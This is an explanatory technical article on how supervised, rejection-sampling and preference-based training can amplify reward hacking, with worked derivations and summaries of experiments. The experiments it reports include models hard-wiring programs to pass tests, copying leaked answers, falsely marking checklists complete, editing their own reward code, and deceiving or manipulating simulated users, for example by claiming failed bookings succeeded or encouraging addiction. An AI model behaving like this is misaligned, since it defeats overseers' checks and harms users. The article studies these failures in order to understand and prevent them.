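Reversing the divergence to $D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_n)$ leads to RL. The gradient becomes a standard policy gradient, which samples from the current model and raises the probability of outputs with high reward. The reward is the logarithm of the output's position in the ranking, with the usual KL penalty. The supervised and RL losses have the same ideal solution, so a flaw in the score that shapes this solution affects the model whichever loss is used.

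In practice, supervised and RL training towards the best-of-n distribution don't optimize the proxy equally well. The supervised loss penalizes a model for missing anything that best-of-n might produce, so a model that cannot match the target exactly tends to spread its probability too widely. The RL loss penalizes it for producing outputs that best-of-n would not, which concentrates it on high-scoring outputs. In a summarization experiment with n = 8, Sessa and colleagues found that the supervised loss alone raised the outputs' position in the score ranking less than the RL loss did, and that an equal mix of the two did about as well as RL. On this evidence, SFT is the weaker optimizer of the same proxy, which gives some protection if the proxy is bad but means less improvement if it is good.

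Distillation also makes the selection harder to undo. A developer who discovers that best-of-64 favours invented citations can switch back to best-of-10 right away, but a model trained on best-of-64 winners has to be retrained. Selection also compounds when it is repeated. Picking the best of n from a model that already reproduces best-of-n is equivalent to picking the best of $n^2$ from the original, and $M$ rounds are equivalent to best-of-$n^M$. If a team fine-tunes on the best of 16 responses and then serves the best of 16 from the new model, ranked by the same reward model, its users get the equivalent of best-of-256. In the example, this raises the share of flawed responses from 15% to 92%, even though each step compares only 16 responses.

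## Training a model on its own filtered outputs

Fine-tuning on best-of-n winners is one kind of rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which means SFT on a model's own filtered outputs. For maths and code, developers usually filter with a pass/fail check instead of a ranking. This method uses the ordinary SFT loss, but its first training step is the same, on average, as a step of RL with the check as the reward.

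### How one round works

1. The model writes several outputs for each prompt, for example 16 programs for each coding problem.
2. An automatic check gives each output a score of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails.
3. The developer keeps some or all of the passing outputs and discards the rest.
4. SFT raises the probability of the outputs that remain.
5. The improved model writes the next batch, and the steps repeat. Researchers call the repeated version expert iteration.

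STaR, an early version of this method, takes only one output per prompt, according to *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025). For difficult problems, it can also include the correct answer in the prompt so that the model writes reasoning that leads to it. Such reasoning can easily pass a check of the final answer even if it is unsound.

*CUA-Master* (2026), a recipe for training agents that operate a computer, runs several rounds of SFT on recordings of successful tasks. Each round starts from the same base model, to avoid drift, and trains on the recordings from all rounds so far. The recipe ends with RL on tasks that have their own automatic checks. Restarting from the base model removes any accidental changes to the weights, but a cheat that passed the check in the first round stays in the training data for every later round.

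### The first training step

Let $r(x,y)$ be 1 if output $y$ passes the check on prompt $x$ and 0 if it fails. The model's pass rate on the prompt is

$$p_\theta(x) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

RL with this reward tries to raise the pass rate, so it needs the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters raises it fastest. Because $\nabla \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$, the gradient is

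$$\nabla p_\theta(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

This is the policy gradient. An RL algorithm can estimate it by sampling outputs from the current model and averaging the term in brackets, which is zero for failed outputs.

In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the outputs come from the reference model. If the developer keeps every pass, SFT moves the parameters in the direction

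$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\,\big]$$

Before the first update, $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the same model, so the two updates point in the same direction. Averaging over only the kept outputs, rather than all the sampled ones, changes only the size of the step. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses the same comparison to place several training methods in one framework, in which rejection-sampling fine-tuning multiplies the gradient by 1 for a correct answer and by 0 for an incorrect one.

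Lambert, in *Q&A 3*, calls SFT on curated outputs the "all-positive" special case of the RL update. He sees a huge difference between the two because RL also pushes worse outputs down. At the first step, though, this makes no difference on average. RL algorithms push outputs down by subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, from every reward. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probability of passing outputs already takes probability away from failures. For the same reason, the average of $\nabla \log \pi_\theta$ over a model's own outputs is zero, so subtracting a constant leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

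The methods differ once the model has changed, because SFT continues with the old model's outputs while RL samples new ones. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) explain in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that a model trained only on successes stays close to the model that wrote them, which limits its progress until it generates a new batch. Staying close also keeps training stable. Without safeguards, training against failures from an outdated batch can push their probabilities ever closer to zero and wreck the model. RL algorithms also usually take several steps on each batch, correcting for the mismatch between the current model and the one that generated the data, so in practice the methods differ partly in how often they collect new data.

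### The rest of the training run

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, describe what happens after the first step. They write the pass rate as an average over the old model's outputs, giving each one the weight $\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and then apply the inequality $z \ge 1 + \log z$ to that weight:

$$p_\theta(x) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)}\left[\,r(x,y)\left(1 + \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)\right]$$

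Training can change only one part of the right-hand side, the average log-probability of the passing outputs, and SFT maximizes it. SFT on filtered data therefore raises a lower bound on the RL objective. The bound equals the pass rate at the start of training and loosens as the model moves away from the reference model, so the connection with RL weakens.

Their example is a choice between two levers. The left lever gives a reward half the time and the right one always does. A policy that chooses at random pulls each equally often, but filtering for success leaves twice as many right pulls as left. SFT on that data gives a policy that pulls right two-thirds of the time, for an average reward of 5/6. RL would train the policy to pull right every time. A second round of sampling and filtering would raise the odds of pulling right from 2:1 to 4:1, and a third to 8:1, so repeated rounds approach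 the RL solution.

Qin and Springenberg also propose a way to get closer to RL without new samples. They give each kept output a weight that grows as the model being trained finds it more probable, and in the lever example this leads to the right lever every time. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on 1,000 curated reasoning traces from another model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a difficult maths competition, with this weighting and 56.7% with plain SFT. They did not measure reward hacking, but a method that follows the RL objective more closely should also exploit any flaw in the filter more fully.

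### Which passing outputs to keep

The match with the policy gradient depends on keeping every pass. Easy prompts then supply most of the training data, so developers often keep the same number of passes for each prompt instead. The average gradient for one prompt becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta}\big[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \,\big|\, r(x,y)=1\big] = \frac{\nabla p_\theta(x)}{p_\theta(x)} = \nabla \log p_\theta(x)$$

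This maximizes the logarithm of the pass rate $p$. It gives each prompt an extra weight of $1/p$ compared with the ordinary policy gradient, so a prompt that the model passes 1% of the time gets 50 times the extra weight of one it passes half the time. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) derives this objective for rejection sampling. It also shows that GRPO, a widely used RL algorithm, maximizes the arcsine of the square root of the pass rate, so GRPO also favours hard prompts, but less strongly.

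The extra weight on hard prompts is useful if the check is sound, but if the check has a loophole, hacks make up the largest share of passes on those prompts. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half are hard. On easy prompts, 20% of the model's outputs are honest solutions that pass and 2% are hacks that pass. On hard prompts, only 0.1% are honest solutions that pass and 2% are hacks that pass. All other outputs fail.

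Out of 1,000 outputs for each kind of prompt, 220 pass on the easy prompts and 21 on the hard ones, and 20 of the passing outputs in each group are hacks. If a developer keeps all 241, hacks make up 17% of the training set. If the developer uses the same model and check but keeps one passing output for every prompt, hacks make up 9% of the easy half and 95% of the hard half, or 52% overall.

The second figure assumes that the developer keeps sampling until each prompt has a pass. With a limited number of samples, many hard prompts have no pass and drop out of the training data, along with the hacks that more sampling would have found.

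| Outputs sampled per prompt | Hard prompts with at least one pass | Hacks in the data, keeping every pass | Hacks in the data, keeping one pass per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 17% | 17% |
| 4 | 8% | 17% | 19% |
| 16 | 29% | 17% | 29% |
| 64 | 74% | 17% | 46% |
| No limit | 100% | 17% | 52% |

A developer who draws more samples to cover the hard problems can therefore end up with worse data, even though the number of "solved" problems goes up. By the same calculation, GRPO gives hacks 28% of the total weight it puts on passing outputs. So in this example, one form of supervised training gives hacks more weight than a standard RL algorithm does, and another gives them less.

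### What the filter does on a single prompt

As with best-of-n, a pass/fail filter treats all passing outputs alike, so the ratio of hacks to honest passes on any single prompt stays the same. On an easy prompt, a model that reproduced the filtered data perfectly would hack on 9% of attempts, up from 2%, and solve the task honestly on 91%, up from 20%. On a hard prompt, it would hack on 95% of attempts. A second round of filtering would change nothing, because every output would already pass.

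Ideal RL with a pass/fail reward has the same property, because it gives equal weight to outputs with equal rewards. If hacking grows further relative to honest solutions, the cause must be something other than the filter's effect on a single prompt.

Hard prompts are one source of reward hacking, because they supply many hacks and few honest solutions. The model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so what it learns from the hard ones may carry over to others. If it learns on hard problems to write programs that recognize the test inputs and return the expected answers, it may start doing so on easy problems that it could have solved honestly. The next round's filter accepts those programs too. Honest skills can also carry over, so a model that gets better at easy problems may begin to solve some of the hard ones.

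Generalization can also favour hacks because they are easier to learn than solutions. Suppose a model hacks one time in ten and otherwise attempts an honest solution. Its hacks always pass, and half of its honest attempts do. If training makes it hack more often on new problems without improving its honest attempts, each round doubles the odds of a hack, as with the levers. After four rounds, the odds have risen from 1:9 to 16:9, so the model hacks 64% of the time.

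The third source is sampling noise. If a prompt has few passing outputs, hacks may be over-represented by chance, and the next model starts from that higher share. Over many rounds, the share can drift until only hacks or only honest solutions remain. If nothing but drift changes the share, a prompt whose passing outputs are 20% hacks at the start has a 20% chance of ending with only hacks.

### Whether hacking spreads to other tasks

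In an early experiment in 2024, researchers looked for this kind of generalization in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They wrote four sets of multiple-choice training tasks that rewarded going along with someone's view. In one set, a user states a false belief and asks a factual question about it. In another, the prompt shows how many points the grader will give each answer, and a wrong answer gets the most. The model could reason in a private scratchpad that did not affect its score.

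The researchers ran 15 rounds of expert iteration. In each round, the model answered 100 prompts from each set five times, and they fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Afterwards, it hacked 2.6 times as often as before, on average, on four sets of tasks it had not trained on. The rate rose by 19 percentage points on a task that involved choosing between a proper program and one hard-wired to pass a faulty set of tests, but by only 1 point on a task where an email assistant could hide a complaint about its own behaviour. The model also reasoned more often in its scratchpad about what the user believed and how its answer would be graded.

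All the training prompts in this experiment were hackable, which is very unusual. The hacks were also easy, since the model only had to choose them from a list.

In a smaller test, the same researchers isolated the effect of the filter by fine-tuning one copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 of its own answers that agreed with the user's opinion, and another on 500 of its own unfiltered answers. The copy trained on agreeable answers scored higher on every set of hackable tasks except the program and email ones. Training on its own answers can't explain the difference, because both copies were trained that way.

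McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, got a more mixed result with GPT-4o mini. They used a series of increasingly serious tasks from earlier research at Anthropic. The model could score by agreeing with a user's philosophical views in the first task, and by overrating a user's bad poems in the second. In the next two, it could score by falsely reporting that a safety-style checklist for an experiment was complete. In the last, it could edit the code that computed its own reward. For each of the first four tasks, they sampled from the latest model, fine-tuned it on the outputs that scored above a threshold, and moved on to the next task. If fewer than ten outputs qualified, they stopped.

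Two of the three standard runs stopped after the poems because the model falsified the checklist too rarely to produce ten examples. In these runs, the model had been fine-tuned on 336 and 310 sycophantic answers, then on only 20 and 10 inflated ratings of poems. The third run had 59 inflated ratings, and then produced 19 false checklists of the first kind and 342 of the second. None of the standard runs produced a model that edited its reward.

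McKee-Reid and colleagues then changed only how they collected the training outputs, keeping the same limit on generated text. The model had up to five attempts at each task, and after each failure it received its score and reflected on how to do better. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-4o mini had never falsified a checklist in 10,240 single attempts, but with repeated attempts and reflection it did so in about 2% of cases on one checklist task. In two of the three runs that used this method, the resulting models edited their own reward, though very rarely.

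A filter can only keep hacks that the model produces, so whether hacking spread depended heavily on the sampling method. The runs were small, used one model, and varied widely in their results, and the tasks gave high scores only for gaming. McKee-Reid and colleagues also found that the model was often less deceptive than its score suggested. In some cases it tried to complete the missing items on the checklist, although the prompt said it was too late.

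### Selecting for sales, votes and engagement

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) used a filter that resembles commercial feedback. El and Zou had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for products, campaign messages for politicians and social media posts about news stories. For each item, a model wrote two versions. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini with different biographies, each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou fine-tuned the model on the majority's choice for 1,024 items in each domain and tested it on 1,024 others. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

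Audiences only slightly preferred the fine-tuned models' messages to the original models'. Qwen won 50.1% of comparisons for sales, 52.4% for elections and 55.4% for social media, and Llama won 56.3%, 54.2% and 52.8%. El and Zou then used GPT-4o to measure how often the messages contained harmful content. They also repeated the experiment with a second audience described only by demographic details such as age and income.

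| Behaviour | Qwen, before → after | Llama, before → after | Qwen, relative change with second audience | Llama, relative change with second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.4% | 2.3% → 2.4% | +8.5% | +10.7% |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.7% → 30.0% | 23.0% → 24.5% | +24.5% | +14.3% |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.7% → 7.0% | 5.1% → 6.4% | −12.0% | +2.0% |
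| Encouraging unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.6% → 1.7% | 1.0% → 1.2% | −13.3% | −7.7% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.7% → 4.0% | 7.8% → 6.6% | −11.9% | −25.1% |

With the first audience, nine of the ten rates rose. Llama's disinformation on social media fell, even though its posts became more popular. With the second audience, only five of the ten rose, although win rates improved in every domain. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation increased with both audiences, so the evidence for those increases is stronger. El and Zou treat populism as a sign of misalignment but acknowledge that it can reflect genuine public sentiment, so it is debatable whether it counts as a failure of the true objective.

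The often-quoted 188.6% increase in social media disinformation is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts, and it comes from a variant that also trained Qwen to predict the audience's comments. Many of the other rates are also low, and Qwen's increase in misrepresentation amounts to about five more pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's pitches also hardly became more popular, so that increase is hard to attribute to the audience's preferences.

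The experiment would be more convincing if it included a comparison model fine-tuned on randomly chosen messages, as the GPT-3.5 test did, because fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour even without a filter. Choosing the better of two outputs can at most double how often a behaviour appears in the training data. Under plain filtering, Qwen's social media disinformation grew by a factor of 2.4, slightly more than selection alone could explain, but the excess is only about seven posts and could be chance.

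### Cleaner filters and cleaner tasks

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) compared several filters with RL on the same tasks. They planted a loophole in a set of maths problems by including the correct answer disguised as a problem ID, and planted a similar one in a set of coding problems. A response counted as truly correct only if it remained correct when they swapped the leaked answer for a wrong one. Their third set, multiple-choice logic questions, needed no planted loophole because a model can guess the right answer.

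One study trained small Qwen models with RLVR and stopped early, when some outputs were hacks but honest solutions were still common. It then fine-tuned these models using three versions of rejection sampling, all of which began by keeping the model's correct answers. Plain filtering then chose a random subset of these, while the other two versions used a detector to choose the answers least likely to be hacks.

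One detector, TRACE from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cuts the model's reasoning short at various points and makes it answer, since a model using a leaked answer can often give it before working through the problem. The other, GRIFT, computes the gradient that training on each response would produce and compresses it into a short list of numbers. It uses these lists to sort the responses into two groups, then has a strong language model inspect 16 examples from each to decide which group contains the hacks.

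For comparison, Wang and colleagues continued the original RLVR run and trained another model with RLVR on versions of the maths and coding problems without the leak.

| Training | Maths, truly correct | Code, truly correct | Logic, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point (RLVR, stopped early) | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Plain filtering | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| TRACE filter | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
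| GRIFT filter | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |
| Continued RLVR with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| RLVR without the loophole | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |

On maths, plain filtering slightly improved the model's true accuracy, while the model trained with continued RLVR learned to copy the leaked answer and lost almost all of its ability to solve problems without the leak. On code, both methods reduced true accuracy to about 16%, but the RL model relied more on the leak. It got 81.9% of problems right when the answer was available, compared with 54.6% after plain filtering.

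The comparison favours filtering in one respect, because filtering used a single round of sampling while the RL run continued until hacking dominated. Repeated rounds of filtering might have done more damage. The test sets were also small, and the drop on code from 19.6% to 15.9% is a difference of ten problems out of 271.

Unlike a pass/fail check, a detector can change the ratio of hacks to honest solutions on the same prompt. On maths, 88% of the responses GRIFT selected were honest by the swapped-answer test, compared with 71% for TRACE. But detectors also make mistakes. On code, training on TRACE's selection left the model's true accuracy below its starting point and raised its accuracy with the leaked answer to 67.2%, so it relied on the leak more than the model trained on a random subset.

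Removing the loophole worked better than any filter. RLVR on the clean problems reached 48.4% on maths and 36.5% on code, well above the best filtered models. Some of that advantage may come from longer training, but the run that continued with the loophole also trained for longer and ended far lower. The same RL method produced the best model on both tasks when the problems did not contain the answer, and by far the worst model on maths when they did.

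## Training on preference pairs without a separate reward model

Preference losses also let a model learn from bad outputs, which a filter would discard. Each training example usually consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that one supervised loss on such pairs can replace both the reward model and the RL stage of RLHF. Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no sampling during training and is much easier to run than RL. It also has no separate reward model for the language model to exploit, though that may not make it safer.

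### The reward model inside the policy

RLHF usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model of preferences. It assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a hidden reward $r(x,y)$, and that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If the reward for $y_w$ is higher by 1, the probability that people prefer it is 73%. If it is higher by 3, the probability is 95%.

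The derivation of DPO starts from the optimum of RL with a KL penalty, $\pi^* = \pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}/Z$. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer, so nobody can compute it in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. Let $h(y)$ be the logarithm of $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained. Putting $\pi_\theta$ in place of $\pi^*$ and maximizing the probability of the observed preferences gives the DPO loss:

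$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of labelled pairs. This is the usual loss for training a reward model, except that $\beta h(y)$, which researchers call the implicit reward, replaces the reward model's output. Any language model has an implicit reward relative to a given reference model and is the optimal policy for that reward. DPO therefore fits a reward model and optimizes a policy against it in the same step.

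For each pair, the gradient raises the log-probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The step is larger the more wrongly the implicit reward ranks the two, so pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect. The original DPO paper found that a version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

DPO has several close relatives. Let $\Delta = h(y_w) - h(y_l)$. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, write the whole family as

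$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\,g(\beta\Delta)\,\big]$$

and compare three choices of $g$:

| Method | $g(z)$ | When it stops pushing the two answers apart |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $-\log \sigma(z)$ | Never, though the push weakens |
| IPO (identity preference optimization) | $(z-1)^2$ | At $z = 1$; beyond that it pulls them back together |
| SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) | $\max(0,\,1-z)$ | At $z = 1$ |

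The stopping point matters because most datasets contain only one judgement per pair. The Bradley-Terry model fits a single judgement best when the preferred answer is certain to win, and certainty requires an infinite difference in reward. DPO therefore keeps widening this difference whatever the value of $\beta$, so the penalty meant to keep the model near the reference has much less effect. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one wrongly labelled pair can drive up the worse answer's probability ratio without limit. In RLHF, the reward model can also become overconfident, but the later RL step still has its own KL penalty.

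### What the loss leaves open

Even without a separate reward model, the preference labels are still a proxy for answer quality. If raters tended to choose longer or more flattering answers, the loss is lowest for a model that also favors such answers. The labels also cover a tiny fraction of the answers a model could give, and the loss depends only on differences within the labelled pairs.

Take one pair with $\beta = 0.1$. At the start, the model is identical to the reference model, so $\Delta = 0$ and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = 0.693$. Suppose that after some training the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by 2 and the rejected answer's by 10. Then

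$$\beta\Delta = 0.1 \times (-2 + 10) = 0.8, \qquad -\log \sigma(0.8) = 0.371$$

The loss has almost halved, yet the preferred answer is only 0.14 times as likely as before. The rejected answer is about 22,000 times less likely. Raising the preferred answer's log-probability by 2 and lowering the rejected one's by 6 would have produced the same loss. The other two methods' losses don't distinguish these cases either. On this pair, IPO's loss falls from 1 to 0.04 and SLiC's from 1 to 0.2.

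Any probability the two answers lose goes to other answers. These may be good ones, such as better-worded versions of the preferred answer, but the loss doesn't require this. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a prompt with only three possible answers. One rater prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and the third never appears in the data. If the reference model gives the first two equal probability, the loss is lowest whenever the trained model also gives them equal probability. A model that gives them 50% each therefore has the same loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third answer 98%.

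The same thing happened when they trained a small neural network on a single preference between two short sequences. They first fine-tuned it on the preferred sequence and then applied DPO, IPO or SLiC. With all three losses, both sequences became less likely, and a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the data.

In language models, the freed probability can even go to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred one. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) describes cases where preference training meant to make a model refuse unsafe prompts made it refuse less often. This tends to happen when the two answers in a pair are similar. If both are refusals, for example, pushing down the rejected one can make the model less likely to refuse. Scoring pairs by how similarly the model represents the two answers identified the ones responsible, and filtering them out prevented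 the problem.

However, a drop in the preferred answers' probability is not always a bad sign. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers first, so almost any later change makes those answers less likely on average. In Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, quality first improved as this probability fell, then worsened after it fell further.

### Overoptimization without a reward model

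The original DPO paper left open how overoptimization would show up in DPO. Rafailov and colleagues ran the first systematic test across the three losses. They trained open Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR, a dataset of Reddit posts with pairs of summaries that people had compared. They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each loss. As a stand-in for the true objective, they had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

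For all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to RL also described these results well. A quadratic in the same distance, the shape they had found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well, so it is unclear from these data whether DPO is more like RL or best-of-n.

When $\beta$ was small, which allowed the model to move further from the reference model, most runs did best a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data, then got worse before it ended. The smallest model moved furthest and declined almost at once, while the larger ones declined less. IPO stayed closer to the reference model than DPO or SLiC at the same $\beta$, and the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline. Additional runs with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and with Anthropic's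 helpfulness and harmlessness data showed similar trends.

Models exploit the labels most clearly through length. The people who labeled these datasets tend to prefer longer answers, and earlier work found that models trained with DPO kept lengthening their answers after their win rate stopped improving. Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of the implicit reward an answer's length alone could explain. Length explained more of it in the smallest model and in models that had to stay close to the reference model. They suggest that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from the reference model, learns the simplest feature that separates the answers. Adding a length penalty changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model but didn't prevent the decline in win rate.

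The usual training statistics did not show when summaries were getting worse. Among models of the same size, the implicit reward's accuracy at ranking pairs had no clear relationship with the win rate, and a lower training loss did not mean better summaries. A developer who chooses the checkpoint with the lowest loss may therefore choose one trained well past the point where its summaries were best.

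In *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Shi, Land and colleagues (2024) looked for better signals in larger models, the 7 and 35 billion parameter versions of Cohere's Command R. They trained the models with DPO, IPO and a loss similar to SLiC, using six settings for each method, on two datasets, one with about 63,000 preference pairs and the other with more than 100,000. A separate reward model compared the trained models' answers to 433 prompts with those from GPT-3.5 Turbo and other systems.

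Models did not reliably improve when training made preferred answers more likely or widened the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers. With DPO and IPO, very wide gaps coincided with a decline in performance after about 1,000 training steps. Models that gave preferred answers a high probability recalled facts better, while those that gave them a somewhat lower probability produced more varied output and answered new prompts better. Shi and colleagues call the harmful extreme likelihood over-optimization, where the proxy is a statistic that developers had treated as a sign of success.

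Too much variety also hurt, and Shi and colleagues found two signs of it in the model's ten most likely next tokens. The first is falling entropy, meaning that the ten probabilities are becoming less even. As the preferred answers become less likely, entropy should rise at first, because the probabilities of other tokens get closer to those of the tokens in the preferred answers. If entropy then starts to fall, the other tokens have probably become the more likely ones. The second sign is a fall in the ten tokens' combined probability, which makes the output more random and can lead a model to switch languages mid-answer. Checking for either sign requires access to the model's probabilities but no new labels.

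These results also cast doubt on the common fix of adding the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred answers to the preference loss, as Meta did for Llama 3.1 and Nvidia for Nemotron. The added loss stops the preferred answers from becoming too unlikely, but a model can still learn the raters' biases from them, and Shi and colleagues found that models could perform worse when they assigned those answers a higher probability.

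*Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses "reward hacking" more narrowly, for cases where DPO reaches a high implicit reward by making rejected answers too improbable. The paper's fix also limits how far training can change the model's internal representations. It raised scores on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of answer quality, by up to half a point, but a better benchmark score is only indirect evidence of less hacking.

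### Repeated training on users' ratings

The experiments so far used fixed sets of pairs. A company that trains on its own users' feedback can collect new ratings for each version of its model, so each version influences the data used to train the next. Williams, Carroll and colleagues simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) with KTO, a preference loss that needs only individual outputs labelled good or bad. KTO suits products with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, since users rarely compare two answers.

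Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The researchers kept the best-rated and worst-rated sixteenths of these as good and bad examples, trained the model on them once, and repeated the process with the new model.

The researchers built four kinds of conversation in which a harmful response could earn a good rating. In the first, people with problems such as addiction talked to the chatbot as if to a therapist, and it learned to encourage the addiction. In the second, a booking tool returned an error that the user could not see, and the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had worked. In the third, users asked whether to try something risky, and it learned to leave out the drawbacks. In the fourth, it learned to agree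 strongly with users' political views, however extreme. These behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training and grew more extreme. Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters, developed similar problems.

In one version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in these users while giving everyone else sensible advice. The formula for the RL optimum predicts this, because it applies to each prompt separately. If the prompt reveals what kind of user is asking, the model scores highest by treating the two groups differently, and good ratings from the other 98% don't change how it treats the vulnerable users. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

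Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards. Mixing in ordinary safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, even when it made up 75% of the training data, though it improved the model's scores on standard tests. Having GPT-4o mini remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some settings. With this filter, the model in the booking conversations stopped lying about the booking, but training then favoured a subtler tactic of talking users out of making one, for example by mentioning bad weather at the destination.

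In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues used a form of expert iteration, which ignores the worst-rated conversations. The results were similar, though training was slower and less reliable. This fits the pattern from best-of-n distillation, where the supervised loss optimized the same score less strongly than RL did. Williams and colleagues argue that the feedback, rather than the algorithm, causes the manipulation, and they expect stronger methods to produce models that manipulate users more effectively.

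All the users were simulated, and the researchers instructed some of them to reward bad behaviour. The researchers also acknowledge that the setup for risky decisions was unrealistic. The experiment shows what these methods do with ratings that people can be manipulated into giving, but not how often real users give such ratings.

### Fresh answers against a fixed dataset

If fixed data cause some of the damage in DPO, training on newly labelled answers from the current model should help. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, tested this by comparing offline and online versions of IPO. The offline version trained on a fixed set of pairs. The online version kept sampling new pairs from the current model, and a learned preference model chose the winner. Online IPO counts as RL in the broad sense, and because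 both versions use the same loss, the comparison shows what fresh data add.

An 11-billion-parameter "golden" preference model labeled the fixed dataset and also measured final quality. The online version used a smaller preference model trained on those labels, so it learned from an imperfect copy of the golden model. The main policies had 770 million parameters, and the tasks covered summarization, helpfulness, harmlessness and general chat.

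Quality rose and then fell with both versions, but online training reached a higher peak on all four tasks and usually did better at the same KL divergence. It did so even though it learned from an imperfect copy of the final judge, while the offline version had labels from the judge itself. On these tasks, the benefit of fresh data outweighed the slightly worse labels.

Tang and colleagues then checked several possible explanations:

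- **Coverage.** They saved all the answers from an online run, shuffled them and used them for offline training. This helped little except on the chat data, so having seen a wide range of answers was not enough.
- **Quality.** Training offline on pairs of answers from a strong, fully trained online model barely improved on the starting model.
- **Ranking ability.** Offline models ranked the pairs in the dataset better than online models did, but wrote worse answers.
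- **The loss.** They replaced IPO with plain SFT on the better answer of each pair. The gap remained on most tasks, though on the chat data offline training did as well as online training or slightly better.
- **Model size.** With policies of up to 11 billion parameters, the gap narrowed slowly but did not close.

Offline training did improve when the data were close to the starting model's own output, with at least one answer in each pair written by that model. This imitates the first stage of online training. It works only at the beginning, because the fixed data soon stop matching the model as it changes.

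Running offline therefore does not by itself make preference training safer. In online training, the preference model becomes less accurate as the policy's answers drift away from the preference model's training data, but in this experiment that did less harm than training on outdated answers.

### More cautious losses

Collecting new labels is expensive, so other researchers have tried to get more protection from the loss itself. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak, because it lets a model put too much weight on answers whose quality the data leave uncertain. Their alternative, χPO, adds a penalty based on $\chi^2$, the divergence that also limits extreme selection in best-of-n sampling. It changes DPO in essentially one place, replacing the logarithm of the probability ratio $z = \pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}}$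 with

$$\phi(z) = z + \log z$$

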